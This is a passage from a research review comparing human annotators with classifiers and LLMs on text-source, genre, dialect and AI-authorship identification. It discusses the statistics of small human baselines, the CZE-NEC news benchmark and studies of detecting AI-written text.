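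They note that three to five annotators per text is standard practice, and recommend that dataset creators consider using more. The bootstrap can't make up for a very small group. With three annotators, it can form only ten different panels of three, all of which reflect only those three people's habits.

### Testing people and models on the same texts

As was done for SuperGLUE, Xu and colleagues compared people's scores on a sample with models' scores on the full test set. For TNEWS, the sample had 100 texts and the full test set had 10,000. Also scoring the models on those 100 texts would remove the effect of an unusually easy or hard sample, and it would take almost no extra work.

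Testing people and the model on the same texts also allows a stronger statistical test. McNemar's test, the standard choice for comparing two classifiers this way, uses only the texts that one got right and the other got wrong. If people and the model are equally good, these texts should split about evenly between them. The formula from Card and colleagues, written in counts, is (b − c)² / (b + c), where b is the number of texts that only people got right and c is the number that only the model got right. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level.

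Suppose people get 71 of 100 texts right and the model gets 59 of the same texts right. The strength of the evidence depends on how far their mistakes overlap:

| | Mistakes overlap a lot | Mistakes overlap only by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 42 |
| Only people right | 16 | 29 |
| Only the model right | 4 | 17 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 12 |
| McNemar's statistic | 144 / 20 = 7.2 | 144 / 46 = 3.1 |

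In the left-hand column, people are right on 16 of the 20 texts where they and the model differ. Twenty coin flips would produce a split at least that uneven about 1.2% of the time. In the right-hand column the gap is also 12 points, but the split is 29 to 17, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time. The scores of 71 and 59 alone don't distinguish the two cases.

Kotawala (2026, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*) calculated how many texts a study saves by giving both sides the same ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 65% and 60%, a study needs about 1,471 texts per side if the two sides get different texts, but 1,028 if they share the texts and their results are moderately correlated (0.3). Across 40 comparisons between LLMs, tests with separate texts needed a median of 2.15 times as many per side as tests with shared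 texts. The saving may be smaller when comparing a person with a model, because they probably share fewer mistakes than two LLMs do.

El Assadi and colleagues scored the models on the same texts as people, but counted a model as different only if its score fell outside the human interval. This ignores the uncertainty in the model's score on 40 to 48 texts, and also which texts the model and the people each got wrong. A paired test such as McNemar's would account for both. However, both methods treat the panel of annotators as fixed, so neither solves the problem of having few annotators.

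### Macro-F1 on a small sample

Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, so how precisely a sample estimates it depends on the number of texts in each class as well as the total. A sample of 100 texts across 25 classes has an average of four texts per class. If an annotator recognises three of the four texts in a class, the Wilson interval for the share they would recognise in the long run is 30% to 95%.

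Averaging over classes cancels much of this noise when all classes are equally common, but they rarely are. Suppose five of the 25 classes have only one text each in the 100-text sample. Those five texts make up 5% of accuracy but 20% of macro-F1. If the annotator never uses one of these labels elsewhere, that class has an F1 of 1 when its text is labeled correctly and 0 when it is missed, so a single text changes macro-F1 by 4 points. If the annotator has an even chance on each of the five texts, they alone give macro-F1 a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, roughly as much as all 100 texts give accuracy.

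*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) gives an example of the same imbalance. Perfect predictions on a rare label raised macro-F1 to 0.84, while perfect predictions on a common one raised it only to 0.59.

Some classes may not appear in the sample. A class that makes up 1% of the test set has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 random texts. Even with 25 equally common classes, the chance that at least one is missing is about one in three. Researchers then have to decide whether to count a missing class as zero or leave it out of the average. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting in clinical assessments, counts it as zero. If three of 25 classes are missing and the F1 scores of the others average 0.70, macro-F1 is 0.62 when missing classes count as zero and 0.70 when they are left out. A comparison is fair only if the same rule applies to people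 and models.

Rare classes can also change which model comes first. *Position* (2026), a paper on models that analyse heart recordings, looked at a macro-averaged score that included labels with as few as one positive test example. Removing the four labels with fewer than ten positive examples put a different model at the top. The score averages over labels as macro F1 does, though it is a different metric. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that confidence intervals need more samples to become reliable for macro-averaged metrics than for metrics that pool all the cases.

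The Wilson formula doesn't work for macro-F1, because macro-F1 isn't a simple share of correct answers. The usual alternative is to bootstrap the texts, calculate macro-F1 for each new sample, and take the middle 95% of the results. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this interval is often erratic on small samples when scores are close to 0 or 1, and proposes adding an equal number of artificial successes and failures to the data. The bootstrap also can't draw a class that is missing from the original 100 texts, so the interval can't account for how well people would have labeled that class.

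Some researchers switch to a different metric. *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026) uses micro-F1 as its main score because several of its categories have very few examples. Micro-F1 is calculated from all the answers pooled together, and it equals accuracy when each text has exactly one label. It is more stable, but it is a poor measure of performance on rare classes.

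Benchmark makers who want to keep macro-F1 can draw the same number of texts from every class, for example 20 from each of 25 classes, or 500 in total. They then have to score the model on the same balanced sample, because precision, and therefore F1, depends on how common each class is.

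## How did people and models compare at identifying the source, genre or topic of a text?

Kydlíček and Libovický tested only four people on 100 articles from the Czech news dataset CZE-NEC, even though one of the four tasks has 25 classes. A fine-tuned transformer beat the people on all four tasks, by 2.7 to 44 points of macro-F1.

### How CZE-NEC works

The dataset covers 1,627,410 articles that six Czech news sites published between January 2000 and August 2022. Kydlíček and Libovický extracted them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed duplicates and pages that were not ordinary Czech articles, such as photo galleries. Copyright law prevents them from distributing the articles, so they released the software that collects the dataset.

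All four tasks use metadata labels.

| Task | Classes | Where the gold label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 6 | The site that published the article |
| Category | 25 | The site's own category for the article, after merging |
| Author gender | 3 (man, woman, mixed) | An automatic guess from the author's name |
| Weekday | 7 | The publication date |

The sites used 3,383 category names between them. In *Implicit Information Extraction from News Stories*, the bachelor's thesis behind the paper, Kydlíček (2023) describes picking 25 of the most common and mapping others onto them. Football and tennis became Sport, and regional sections such as Prague became Home. He dropped vague names such as News and Tips.

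A commercial service called Namsor guessed each author's gender from their name. Kydlíček and Libovický acknowledge that nobody can reliably infer a person's gender this way, but they consider the guess a reasonable proxy in Czech. They also note that the person who signs an article may not have written most of it, especially when the text comes from a news agency.

Models get only the body of the article, without the headline or the short summary above the text. Kydlíček and Libovický split the articles by date, with the oldest 85% for training, the next 7.5% for validation and the newest 7.5% for testing. Splitting by date shows whether a model still works on later news, but the mix of labels can change between training and testing. Novinky.cz, for example, makes up a much smaller share of the test set than of the training set. The best model chose Novinky.cz too often, and only 30% of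 the articles it attributed to the site came from there.

The training set for source and weekday has 1,383,298 articles. The sets for category (879,019) and author gender (919,840) are smaller because some articles lack those labels.

The best model starts from RobeCzech, a Czech language model with about 126 million parameters. Kydlíček and Libovický trained it further on the text of the articles, then fine-tuned it on the labels, using recent articles more often than old ones. The model takes only the first 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each article as input.

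### The test with four annotators

For the human baseline, Kydlíček and Libovický drew 100 articles at random from the test articles with labels for all four tasks. Four instructors labelled them in a Google Sheet that listed every possible answer. The paper reports no practice with feedback, so the annotators apparently had to rely on what they already knew about Czech news.

Kydlíček and Libovický averaged the four annotators' individual scores, so the human baseline reflects a typical annotator in this group, not the group's combined answers. They also tested the model on the same 100 articles as the annotators, which was not done for SuperGLUE or CLUE. The paper gives only macro-F1, but the thesis also gives accuracy.

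| Task | Best macro-F1 from guessing | People, macro-F1 | Model, macro-F1 | People, accuracy | Model, accuracy | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 16.7 | 27.03 | 71.22 | 30.25 | 80.00 | 0.08 |
| Category | 4.0 | 40.26 | 52.04 | 60.76 | 79.59 | 0.65 |
| Author gender | 33.3 | 50.09 | 52.79 | 61.75 | 79.00 | 0.20 |
| Weekday | 14.3 | 13.53 | 28.37 | 13.75 | 29.00 | 0.01 |

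The model scored about the same on these 100 articles as on the full test set, where its macro-F1 was 71.04 for source, 56.06 for category, 51.94 for gender and 29.68 for weekday. So the sample was not unusually easy or hard for the model.

#### Source

People named the correct site in 121 of 400 answers, not much better than the 67 or so expected from random guessing among six sites. They also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.08.

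Deník.cz published 41% of the articles in the dataset. If its share of the sample was similar, always answering "Deník.cz" would have given an accuracy of about 41%, compared with the annotators' 30.25%, but a macro-F1 of only about 10. The annotators may not have known how common each site was, whereas the model could learn this from the training set.

The model named the right site for 80 of the 100 articles (Wilson interval 71% to 87%), so the choice of articles cannot explain its 50-point lead over the annotators.

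#### Category

Category is the only task on which the annotators agreed well, and the one where they were furthest above chance, with a macro-F1 ten times what guessing could reach. The model still outperformed them by 11.8 points in macro-F1 and 18.8 points in accuracy.

The macro-F1 gap is less reliable than the accuracy gap, because 100 articles are few for 25 categories. Rare categories are also hard for the model. On the full test set, its F1 was 97.87 for Sport but 8.28 for Interviews, and it never correctly identified an article in Podcasts or Bicycle. The accuracy gap depends less on rare categories, and the annotators' average accuracy of 60.76% is below the interval for the model's accuracy, which is about 71% to 86%.

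#### Author gender

The 2.7-point gap in macro-F1 is too small to mean much with 100 articles, mainly because of the "mixed" class, for articles with both male and female authors. The model's precision and recall in the thesis imply that about 63% of the test articles are labelled "man", 35% "woman" and 2% "mixed". A sample of 100 would therefore contain about two mixed articles, which would determine a third of the macro-F1.

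Suppose the sample had two mixed articles, and an annotator answered "mixed" four times and was right once. The F1 for that class would be 2 × 1 / (4 + 2), or 0.33. This would add 11 points to the annotator's macro-F1 compared with someone who found neither article, four times the gap between people and the model.

The model's lead over the annotators is much larger in accuracy, at 79.00% against 61.75%. The annotators' accuracy is about what someone would get by answering "man" every time. Their macro-F1 was much higher than the score of about 26 that this strategy would get, so they identified some of the articles by women.

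Kydlíček and Libovický included this task to test whether models pick up an author's gender, which could lead to discriminatory output in other applications. They took the generally low scores as a sign that the risk is probably low. But the "mixed" class lowers the model's average here too. On the full test set, the model's F1 was 80.67 for men, 67.75 for women and 7.41 for mixed authorship, so it distinguished men from women better than its macro-F1 of 52 suggests.

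#### Weekday

The four annotators did no better than chance at identifying the weekday, getting 55 of 400 answers right when random guessing would get about 57. They also agreed with each other about as often as they would have by guessing independently (kappa = 0.01).

The model was right about twice as often as chance, both on the sample and on the full test set of 122,056 articles, so the articles contain some information about the day, but not enough to identify it most of the time. The model often confused neighbouring days. For example, it assigned 24% of the Wednesday articles to Thursday.

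### Scores with less training data

Kydlíček and Libovický also fine-tuned RobeCzech on only the 50,000 most recent training articles that had all four labels. The table compares the macro-F1 of the two versions on the full test set with the annotators' scores on 100 articles. Neither version had the extra training that the best model received.

| Task | People | RobeCzech, 50,000 articles | RobeCzech, all training articles |
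|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 27.03 | 59.48 | 69.74 |
| Category | 40.26 | 36.55 | 54.35 |
| Author gender | 50.09 | 44.97 | 51.18 |
| Weekday | 13.53 | 17.42 | 29.43 |

When trained on 50,000 articles, the model had a lower macro-F1 than people on category and author gender. It was still more accurate than people on both, at 77.46% for category and 69.95% for gender. This is probably because 50,000 articles include few examples of the rarest labels, which count for more in macro-F1 than in accuracy. On source, the model scored more than double the human score even with this smaller training set.

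They also fine-tuned Ada, the cheapest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, on the same 50,000 articles and tested it on 10,000 random test articles with complete labels. It scored 67.30 on source, 44.76 on category, 42.92 on gender and 19.49 on weekday. RobeCzech, trained on the same articles, did better on source and gender but worse on category and weekday.

### What Kydlíček and Libovický concluded

Kydlíček and Libovický write that the annotators' low agreement and low macro-F1 show that the tasks are "indeed challenging". For source and weekday, the scores show that these four people could not do the task reliably under these conditions. But the annotators worked without labelled examples, so the experiment cannot show whether the texts were hard or the annotators lacked information that the model got from its training set.

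The inference is weakest for category, where the annotators chose the recorded label for about 60% of articles. Their agreement with each other was 0.65, which Kydlíček describes as substantial.

### A later use of the dataset

Jirkovsky (2024) included CZE-NEC in Czech-Bench, a set of Czech-language tests for LLMs that he built for a master's thesis. He used only the category task and described its labels as "rather noisy". In the revised version of the dataset he used, a third of the articles had the label "none", and several categories, such as Economy, Business and Finance, overlapped.

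He solved this by keeping five broad categories (foreign news, domestic news, sport, culture and economy) with 200 articles in each. The models saw only the opening paragraph and five solved examples. Claude 3 Haiku got 81.3% right and GPT-3.5 Turbo 78.9%, compared with 20% for guessing. Both models are now several generations old.

These scores are not comparable with the annotators' 60.76%. Jirkovsky's test has different articles, less text to read and 5 categories instead of 25, and he did not collect a human baseline for it. People might do much better on his version, since he removed many of the easily confused categories.

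Some papers report "human performance" on text classification without testing human readers. *Leveraging Automated Machine Learning for Text Classification* (Blohm, Hanussek and Kintz, 2021), for instance, uses the term for the best score of a model that data scientists built by hand.

### Genre and topic in TGeGUM

Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, tested people on genre, the kind of text a sentence comes from. They used GUM, an English corpus drawn from 11 types of source, including fiction, academic writing, interviews, textbooks and video blogs. The gold label is the source type in the corpus's metadata. They call their extended corpus, which adds the new human labels, TGeGUM.

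Barrett and colleagues hired 12 annotators at €34.21 an hour for 32 hours each. All had a bachelor's or master's degree and rated their English as proficient or native. They labelled 9,124 single sentences and 1,796 passages of five sentences, with three people labelling each text. The researchers mixed the texts so that nobody saw the same sentence both alone and in a passage.

GUM has no official definitions of its genres, so the guidelines used descriptions from the source websites or from Wikipedia. All the annotators first tried the task on 20 texts, and Barrett and colleagues answered general questions throughout. But the annotators did not know that gold genre labels existed, so they could not learn from them.

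Barrett and colleagues compared the majority vote of the three annotators with the gold labels. They then fine-tuned DeBERTa on the gold labels. The kappa in the table is Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

| Text | People, accuracy | DeBERTa, accuracy | People, macro-F1 | DeBERTa, macro-F1 | Kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 67.68 | 73.20 | 59.92 | 70.74 | 0.53 |
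| Five-sentence passage | 81.11 | 89.49 | 74.75 | 88.02 | 0.66 |

The human scores come from the development set and the model's from the test set, so they are based on different texts. Each set has about 1,100 sentences and 220 passages. Gaps of 5.5 and 8.4 points in accuracy would be unlikely to arise by chance if every text were an independent draw. But all the sentences in one document have the same genre, so a few hard documents in either set could move the scores more than independent texts would. The model is probably better than the panel, though the size of its lead is uncertain.

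People did far better at identifying genre than at naming a Czech news site. Guessing among 11 genres gives a macro-F1 of at most 9, and the annotators reached 60 from a single sentence. However, the genre score comes from panels of three, which usually score higher than individuals do on average, and Kydlíček and Libovický reported an average of individuals.

Many errors on single sentences happened because the sentence did not reveal its genre. All three annotators labelled "Is that all that's left?" as conversation, but it comes from a work of fiction. They also attributed a sentence about failure and great poetry to a textbook, but it came from an interview. Showing five sentences instead of one raised the annotators' accuracy by 13 points and the model's by 16.

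The annotators had some idea of when they were guessing. They could mark a label as unsure, and texts with more of these marks were less likely to have the correct majority label (the correlation was −0.29 for sentences and −0.34 for passages).

Barrett and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to predict the annotators' majority label instead of the gold label, which is the recorded genre. It matched the majority label on 75.88% of sentences and 80.83% of passages. For passages, the recorded genre was thus easier for the model to learn than the annotators' choice.

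The same annotators labelled each text's topic with the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to arrange books by subject. There is no record of the correct topic for these texts, so Barrett and colleagues could measure agreement but not accuracy. With 10 broad topics, kappa was 0.52 for both sentences and passages. With 100 narrower topics, it was 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for passages. Agreement on sentences was higher partly because annotators often agreed that a short sentence had no identifiable topic.

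### Language varieties and dialects

Another kind of source label identifies a text's language variety. In shared tasks (competitions on common data) held in 2014 and 2015, systems had to tell apart similar languages, such as Croatian and Serbian, or varieties of one language, such as Brazilian and European Portuguese, using short excerpts from journalism. The best 2015 system in the main track reached 95.54% accuracy over 14 classes.

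In *Discriminating Similar Languages* (2016), Goutte, Léger and colleagues asked native speakers to label 12 of the sentences that were hardest for the 22 submitted systems in each of three language groups. Most were sentences that no system had labelled correctly.

| Group | Annotators | Expected from guessing | Average annotator | Best annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnian, Croatian, Serbian | 6 | 33.3 | 16.66 | 25.00 |
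| Brazilian and European Portuguese | 10 | 50.0 | 67.50 | 91.66 |
| Argentine and Peninsular Spanish | 17 | 50.0 | 54.90 | 83.33 |

Goutte and colleagues selected sentences that the systems got wrong, so these scores don't show that the systems were better than people. Every system scored zero on the 12 sentences from the first group, while the annotators scored 16.66%. A fair comparison would need a random sample of sentences, on which people would probably score much better.

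The below-chance score in the first group might mean that some gold labels are wrong, though Goutte and colleagues say they can neither confirm nor rule this out. Wrong labels were already a problem for British and American English, which the organisers dropped after 2014. Newspapers in one country had republished articles from the other, so the labels recorded where an article appeared, not which variety its author wrote in.

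Annotators can disagree because of their own backgrounds. For example, one Portuguese sentence mentioned three Brazilian football clubs but contained words for "midfielder" and "season" found only in European Portuguese. All eight Brazilian annotators correctly labelled it European, while both Portuguese annotators labelled it Brazilian. Goutte and colleagues noticed that people tended to be better at recognising that a text is not in their own variety than that it is.

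Annotators found Arabic dialects even harder to identify. For *Toward Micro-Dialect Identification in Diaglossic and Code-Switched Environments* (2020), two native speakers from different Arab countries tried to name the country and then the state or province that each of 1,050 tweets came from. They found the second step so hard that the researchers abandoned it, and one annotator called it "impossible". When naming countries, the annotators could answer "unknown", and their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.16. Kappa was 0.47 on the 483 tweets for which both named a country.

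## Why can a model beat people at naming a text's source or topic?

The CZE-NEC model received only the start of each article, so its lead over the annotators didn't come from having more text. Either it had learned things that the annotators didn't know, or it used details in the articles that they missed.

Several explanations are possible, and the scores alone can't distinguish between them. Studies of AI-written text help because researchers generate or collect the texts themselves, so they know each text's origin, which is the gold label. Researchers can also rewrite the texts, limit the training examples or train the readers, and measure how the scores change.

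### Labelled examples

The model learned the source task from nearly 1.4 million labelled articles, while the annotators apparently saw none. The GLUE experiment suggests that the number of labelled examples matters a lot, since BERT no longer outperformed people when Nangia and Bowman cut its training sets to 1,000 examples.

In *M4GT-Bench*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024) asked people to name which LLM wrote a text, or to recognise that a person did. The annotators, who were PhD students and postdocs in language technology, saw five labelled examples, about one for each of the four possible writers, before labelling 43 texts per group. Their average accuracy was 21.2%, and the best group reached 27.4%, when guessing would give 25%. Guessing on all 172 texts that the four groups labelled would usually score between about 19% and 31%, so these people learned nothing measurable from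 the examples. Weak English doesn't explain this, because the native English speakers scored only 15.5%.

RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer, reached 97.0% on a harder version of the task with seven possible writers, using a collection of about 100,000 texts. But its accuracy depended on the kinds of text it had seen in training. When Wang, Mansurov and colleagues left one kind out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 37% for scientific abstracts and 78% for student essays.

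The fairest test would give people and the model the same number of examples, either by training the model on five texts or by showing people thousands with the answers, but M4GT-Bench did neither. More recent results show that a model doesn't need labelled examples of the task. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave LLMs a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. With no examples in the prompt, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94.4% at judging who wrote the prose, so whatever it knew about AI writing came from its earlier training.

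### What practice does for people

If annotators score badly because they lack examples, practice should help them. Without practice, they do little better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants recognised AI-written self-presentations with 50–52% accuracy. Subject knowledge doesn't reliably replace practice. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts of academic writing and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

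Feedback helped the Czech speakers tested by Milička and colleagues. Each additional pair of texts raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, which more than doubles the odds over a session of 17 pairs. Feedback also weakened participants' misleading tendency to assume that the text they found easier to read was the human one. Their odds of being right were higher when that assumption was correct, by a factor of about eight without feedback and about three with it.

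Feedback alone isn't always enough for people to improve, though. In *Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022), students played a game in which a passage began with human writing and could switch to machine-generated text at any sentence. They had to spot the switch, and they saw the right answer after every round. One group received course credit just for playing and did not improve. The other group received a detailed guide and credit based on their scores, and they improved with practice (correlation 0.42). The experiment can't show whether the guide or the incentive made the difference.

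The best human results come from people who had practised long before the study began, such as the five frequent LLM users whom Russell and colleagues tested as experts. The experts labelled five batches of 60 articles, while the non-experts labelled only the first batch. Half of each batch came from American publications, and an LLM wrote the other half to match their titles and subtitles. The five batches included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, articles that an LLM had paraphrased, and articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, some of them written to sound more human.

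The experts received no feedback during the study. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when it missed an AI article. The best automatic detector, a version of Pangram, also missed one AI article, but it wrongly flagged four human articles as well. The experts looked for particular words that LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". The non-experts were suspicious of any fancy word, and they believed AI makes more grammatical mistakes than people do, when it makes fewer.

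Individual experts were less reliable than the vote. One identified between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of those written to sound human. This expert relied too much on informal language as a sign of a human writer, so practice on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

The kind of practice seems to matter too. Milička and colleagues found no relationship between how often participants used AI and how well they did. Some of Russell and colleagues' non-experts also used LLMs, but not for writing. Editing an LLM's output every day probably teaches people more about its style than asking the LLM questions does, although nine annotators are too few to confirm this.

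For CZE-NEC, the equivalent experts would be editors, or people who have read all six news sites daily for years. If they scored far above 27.03 on source, that would mean the annotators scored low because they were unfamiliar with the sites. Kydlíček and Libovický did not report which sites their annotators read.

### Traces that readers don't count

People and classifiers can use different evidence from the same text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues, 2019) showed this with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates, each with a probability. The researchers varied how many candidates it could choose from, then tested how well university students, a simple classifier that counts words, and a fine-tuned BERT could detect the generated text.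 The students had worked through ten examples as a group beforehand.

| Words GPT-2 could choose from | Students, accuracy | Word counts, accuracy | BERT, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 most likely | 64 | 79 | 88 |
| The most likely, up to 96% of the total probability | 77 | 60 | 81 |
| All words | 71 | 59 | 79 |

When GPT-2 could choose only from the 40 most likely words, it rarely wrote anything odd, so the students had little to spot. But it overused common words. The 500 most common tokens made up as much as 80% of its text, while human writers needed at least 1,100 to cover the same share. Readers don't notice this, but a program can detect it by counting words. When GPT-2 could choose from more words, it made more strange choices that the students could spot, but its word counts were closer to those of human writing.

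In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers*, Maronikolakis, Schutze and Stevenson (2020) mixed real headlines from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation with GPT-2 imitations and asked 124 students and staff at the University of Sheffield which were real. The participants got 50.4% right. All eight classifiers did better, the weakest by only 0.2 points. BERT reached 85.7%, but it classified "Violence Restricting Rescue Of Australian" as real, while 81% of the participants recognised it as generated. The participants noticed that the headline made no sense, whereas BERT probably relied on patterns in the wording.

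Readers may overlook formatting as well. Desai and colleagues had LLMs name the company behind an AI-written text and explain their answers. Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to the explanations, GPT models leave out the comma before "and" in a list, Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks, and Claude puts spaces around dashes. An LLM's explanation may not match what determined its answer, but similar habits could also distinguish one newspaper from another.

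Removing such traces directly tests how much a classifier depends on them. In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) trained a classifier on only the frequencies of words and word pairs to name which of seven LLMs had written a passage about financial risk. He then had other models rewrite the passages and tested the classifier again.

| Passages | Accuracy of the word-count classifier |
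|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% |
| Rewritten to evade detection | 46.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% |

Changing the style of the texts cut a fine-tuned transformer's accuracy from 96.0% to 9.4%. Guessing would give 14.3%, so its errors were not random. Since the rewriting kept the broad content, both classifiers must have relied mainly on surface wording.

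Rewritten passages still contained clues to their original author. When Armstrong added rewritten passages to the training data, a classifier based on short sequences of characters identified the LLM at least 99.3% of the time on the same kinds of rewriting. The first classifier's sharp drop shows that it had learned the wording of the original passages.

For news, Kydlíček and Libovický included a simpler model based on words, word pairs and counts of things like digits and capitalised words. It scored a macro-F1 of 37.27 on source on the full test set, ten points above the annotators' score on their 100 articles. It scored 32.77 on category, below the annotators' 40.26. Readers are better at working out what an article is about than at noticing vocabulary that distinguishes one site from another. But the transformer scored 69.74 on source, so distinctive words and phrases explain only part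 of its lead. The simpler model also excluded words found in more than 1% of the articles, so it couldn't count common words the way Ippolito and colleagues' classifier did.

A good experiment for CZE-NEC would be to have an LLM rewrite all 100 articles in one neutral style while keeping the facts. If the model's source score then fell sharply, its lead over people would have depended on house style. If the score held up, the model was probably using content, such as the towns and people each site covers.

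Discussion doesn't help annotators identify a text's source if none of them can see the signs of it. In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024), three computer science students labelled 100 human and 100 ChatGPT texts as human, machine or undecided. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.14 to 0.94 after they discussed their disagreements, but they still called 94 texts undecided, 79 of them by ChatGPT. All their other labels were correct, but they had recognised only 21 of the 100 ChatGPT texts. On a related set of texts, the detector GPTZero was 97.3% accurate.

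### Label conventions

Fine-tuning also teaches a model how a newsroom categorizes its stories. Kydlíček and Libovický acknowledge that some of their 25 categories are debatable. For example, they could have merged Entrepreneurship with Business, and they think Lifestyle and Health should have been separate. An annotator reading about a bakery opening a second shop has to guess whether the gold label is Entrepreneurship or Business.

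Conventions differ between sites too. Articles from iDnes.cz fall into 21 of the 25 categories, but those from iRozhlas.cz fall into only 8. A model that recognised the style of iRozhlas.cz could rule out 17 categories without using the article's topic. Nobody has tested whether the CZE-NEC model does this. Researchers could test this by telling annotators which site each article came from and which categories that site uses. If the annotators' category score rose towards the model's, conventions would explain much of the gap.

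LLMs can also lose points when a benchmark's labels follow an unfamiliar convention. The benchmarks that Desai and colleagues used count any human text that an LLM has edited as AI prose, though the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of only 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on texts with human ideas and AI prose, and at least 96.5% on the other three combinations. Light edits may just be hard to detect, but the text alone also doesn't show how much editing a benchmark requires before it counts a text as AI prose. Pangram ignores very light edits, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these texts.

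### How common each label is

A model learns from its training data how often each label occurs, and can choose the more common one when the text doesn't settle the label. Annotators usually have to guess the proportions. In the headline study, 2,329 of the 3,435 answers concerned generated headlines, so always answering "generated" would have scored 67.8% on average, 17 points more than the participants did. In Ippolito and colleagues' study, half the texts were machine-generated, but more than 70% of the "definitely" answers from the first annotators, untrained crowd workers, were "definitely human". Their accuracy was around 50%.

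This is easy to test by telling annotators how common each label is, as Nangia and Bowman did for GLUE tasks with equally common labels. In CZE-NEC, that information would probably make only a modest difference, because always choosing the most common site would be right only about half as often as the model. Relying on the proportions can also cause a model to make errors when they change over time, as happened with Novinky.cz.

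### Tired annotators and long lists of labels

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues reduced the number of possible writers from seven to four because they expected annotators to lose patience. They did not measure the effect of the longer list, but other studies show that annotators' attention does lapse.

Dugan and colleagues included some rounds in which the passage switched to a completely different news article. They expected players to find these trivial, but players averaged 2.75 points out of 5, compared with about 1.31 for random play. Milička and colleagues excluded 33 of their 291 participants for failing simple checks, such as naming the topic of the texts they had just read. Without such checks, a benchmark's human baseline would include these people's answers.

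Tiredness is a weaker explanation for the large gaps. Among the participants without feedback whom Milička and colleagues kept, accuracy did not fall measurably over the session. But their session was short, whereas each CZE-NEC annotator made 400 decisions. Comparing annotators' accuracy on their first and last 25 articles would show whether tiredness mattered, provided they saw the articles in random order.

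The number of labels can't be the main reason models beat people at these tasks. On CZE-NEC, the model beat people by 44 points with six sites to choose from, but by only 12 points with 25 categories. People also do badly at telling human from AI text, a task with only two labels. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people, whose ratings did not distinguish human writing from that of any of six LLMs.

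Models can use lists that are too long for any annotator to remember. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to identify who wrote anonymous peer reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Adding a list of 3,672 reviewers to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on 2,000 reviews from 55.4% to 76.1%.

### Text seen in pretraining

An LLM's pretraining data may include the test texts. Kydlíček and Libovický took their articles from Common Crawl, which is also a common source of pretraining data. An LLM trained on an article's original web page might have memorized the publisher's name. They split the dataset by date and tested on the newest articles, which makes this less likely for the model they tested but doesn't prevent it for LLMs trained later.

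Desai and colleagues tested for this by using texts that the models could not have seen. Some were never public, including 15,136 ICML reviews. Fable 5.2 named the correct reviewer for 55% of these reviews without a list of candidates. Others were published after the release of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model. Opus 5.5 named the account behind 17% of new Reddit comments and at least one author of 43% of new papers on language technology that Pangram did not label as AI-written.

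The models had probably been trained on other texts by the same people, though they had not memorised these ones. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Opus 5.5's rating of its familiarity with an account, given only the name, predicted its success better than the account's activity did. Similarly, Russell and colleagues found that people who had read a lot of ChatGPT's writing recognised it easily.

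Some of this recognition depends on content. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords about a new paper and asked it to name two researchers working on that problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. Given the title and abstract, it did so for 53% of the papers, and when asked to identify the author from the full text, it succeeded for 76%. Knowing who works on what therefore accounts for a large part of the result, and the full text adds more. A model could identify a news site from its regular subjects in the same way.

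### The darknet study

Ranaldi, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2022), in *The Dark Side of the Language*, tested how reading the test texts without their labels affects a model. They used texts from the darknet, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach, because BERT is very unlikely to have seen these in pretraining. The main task was to classify texts as coming from legal or illegal activity. The researchers fine-tuned BERT in three ways: directly, after extra pretraining on the training texts, and after extra pretraining on both the training and test texts. In the extra pretraining, BERT learned to fill in hidden words, so it never saw the test labels.

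| Task | Accuracy, fine-tuning only | With extra pretraining on training texts | With extra pretraining on all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay or legal darknet drug pages | 94.4 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| Legal or illegal drug pages | 84.4 | 83.8 | 89.7 |
| Legal or illegal forums | 65.2 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| Train on drug pages, test on forums | 50.7 | 51.7 | 55.6 |

Reading the test texts helped most on the drug pages, where it added 5.9 points. On the forums, most of the gain came from the training texts alone. Results varied by two or three points between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

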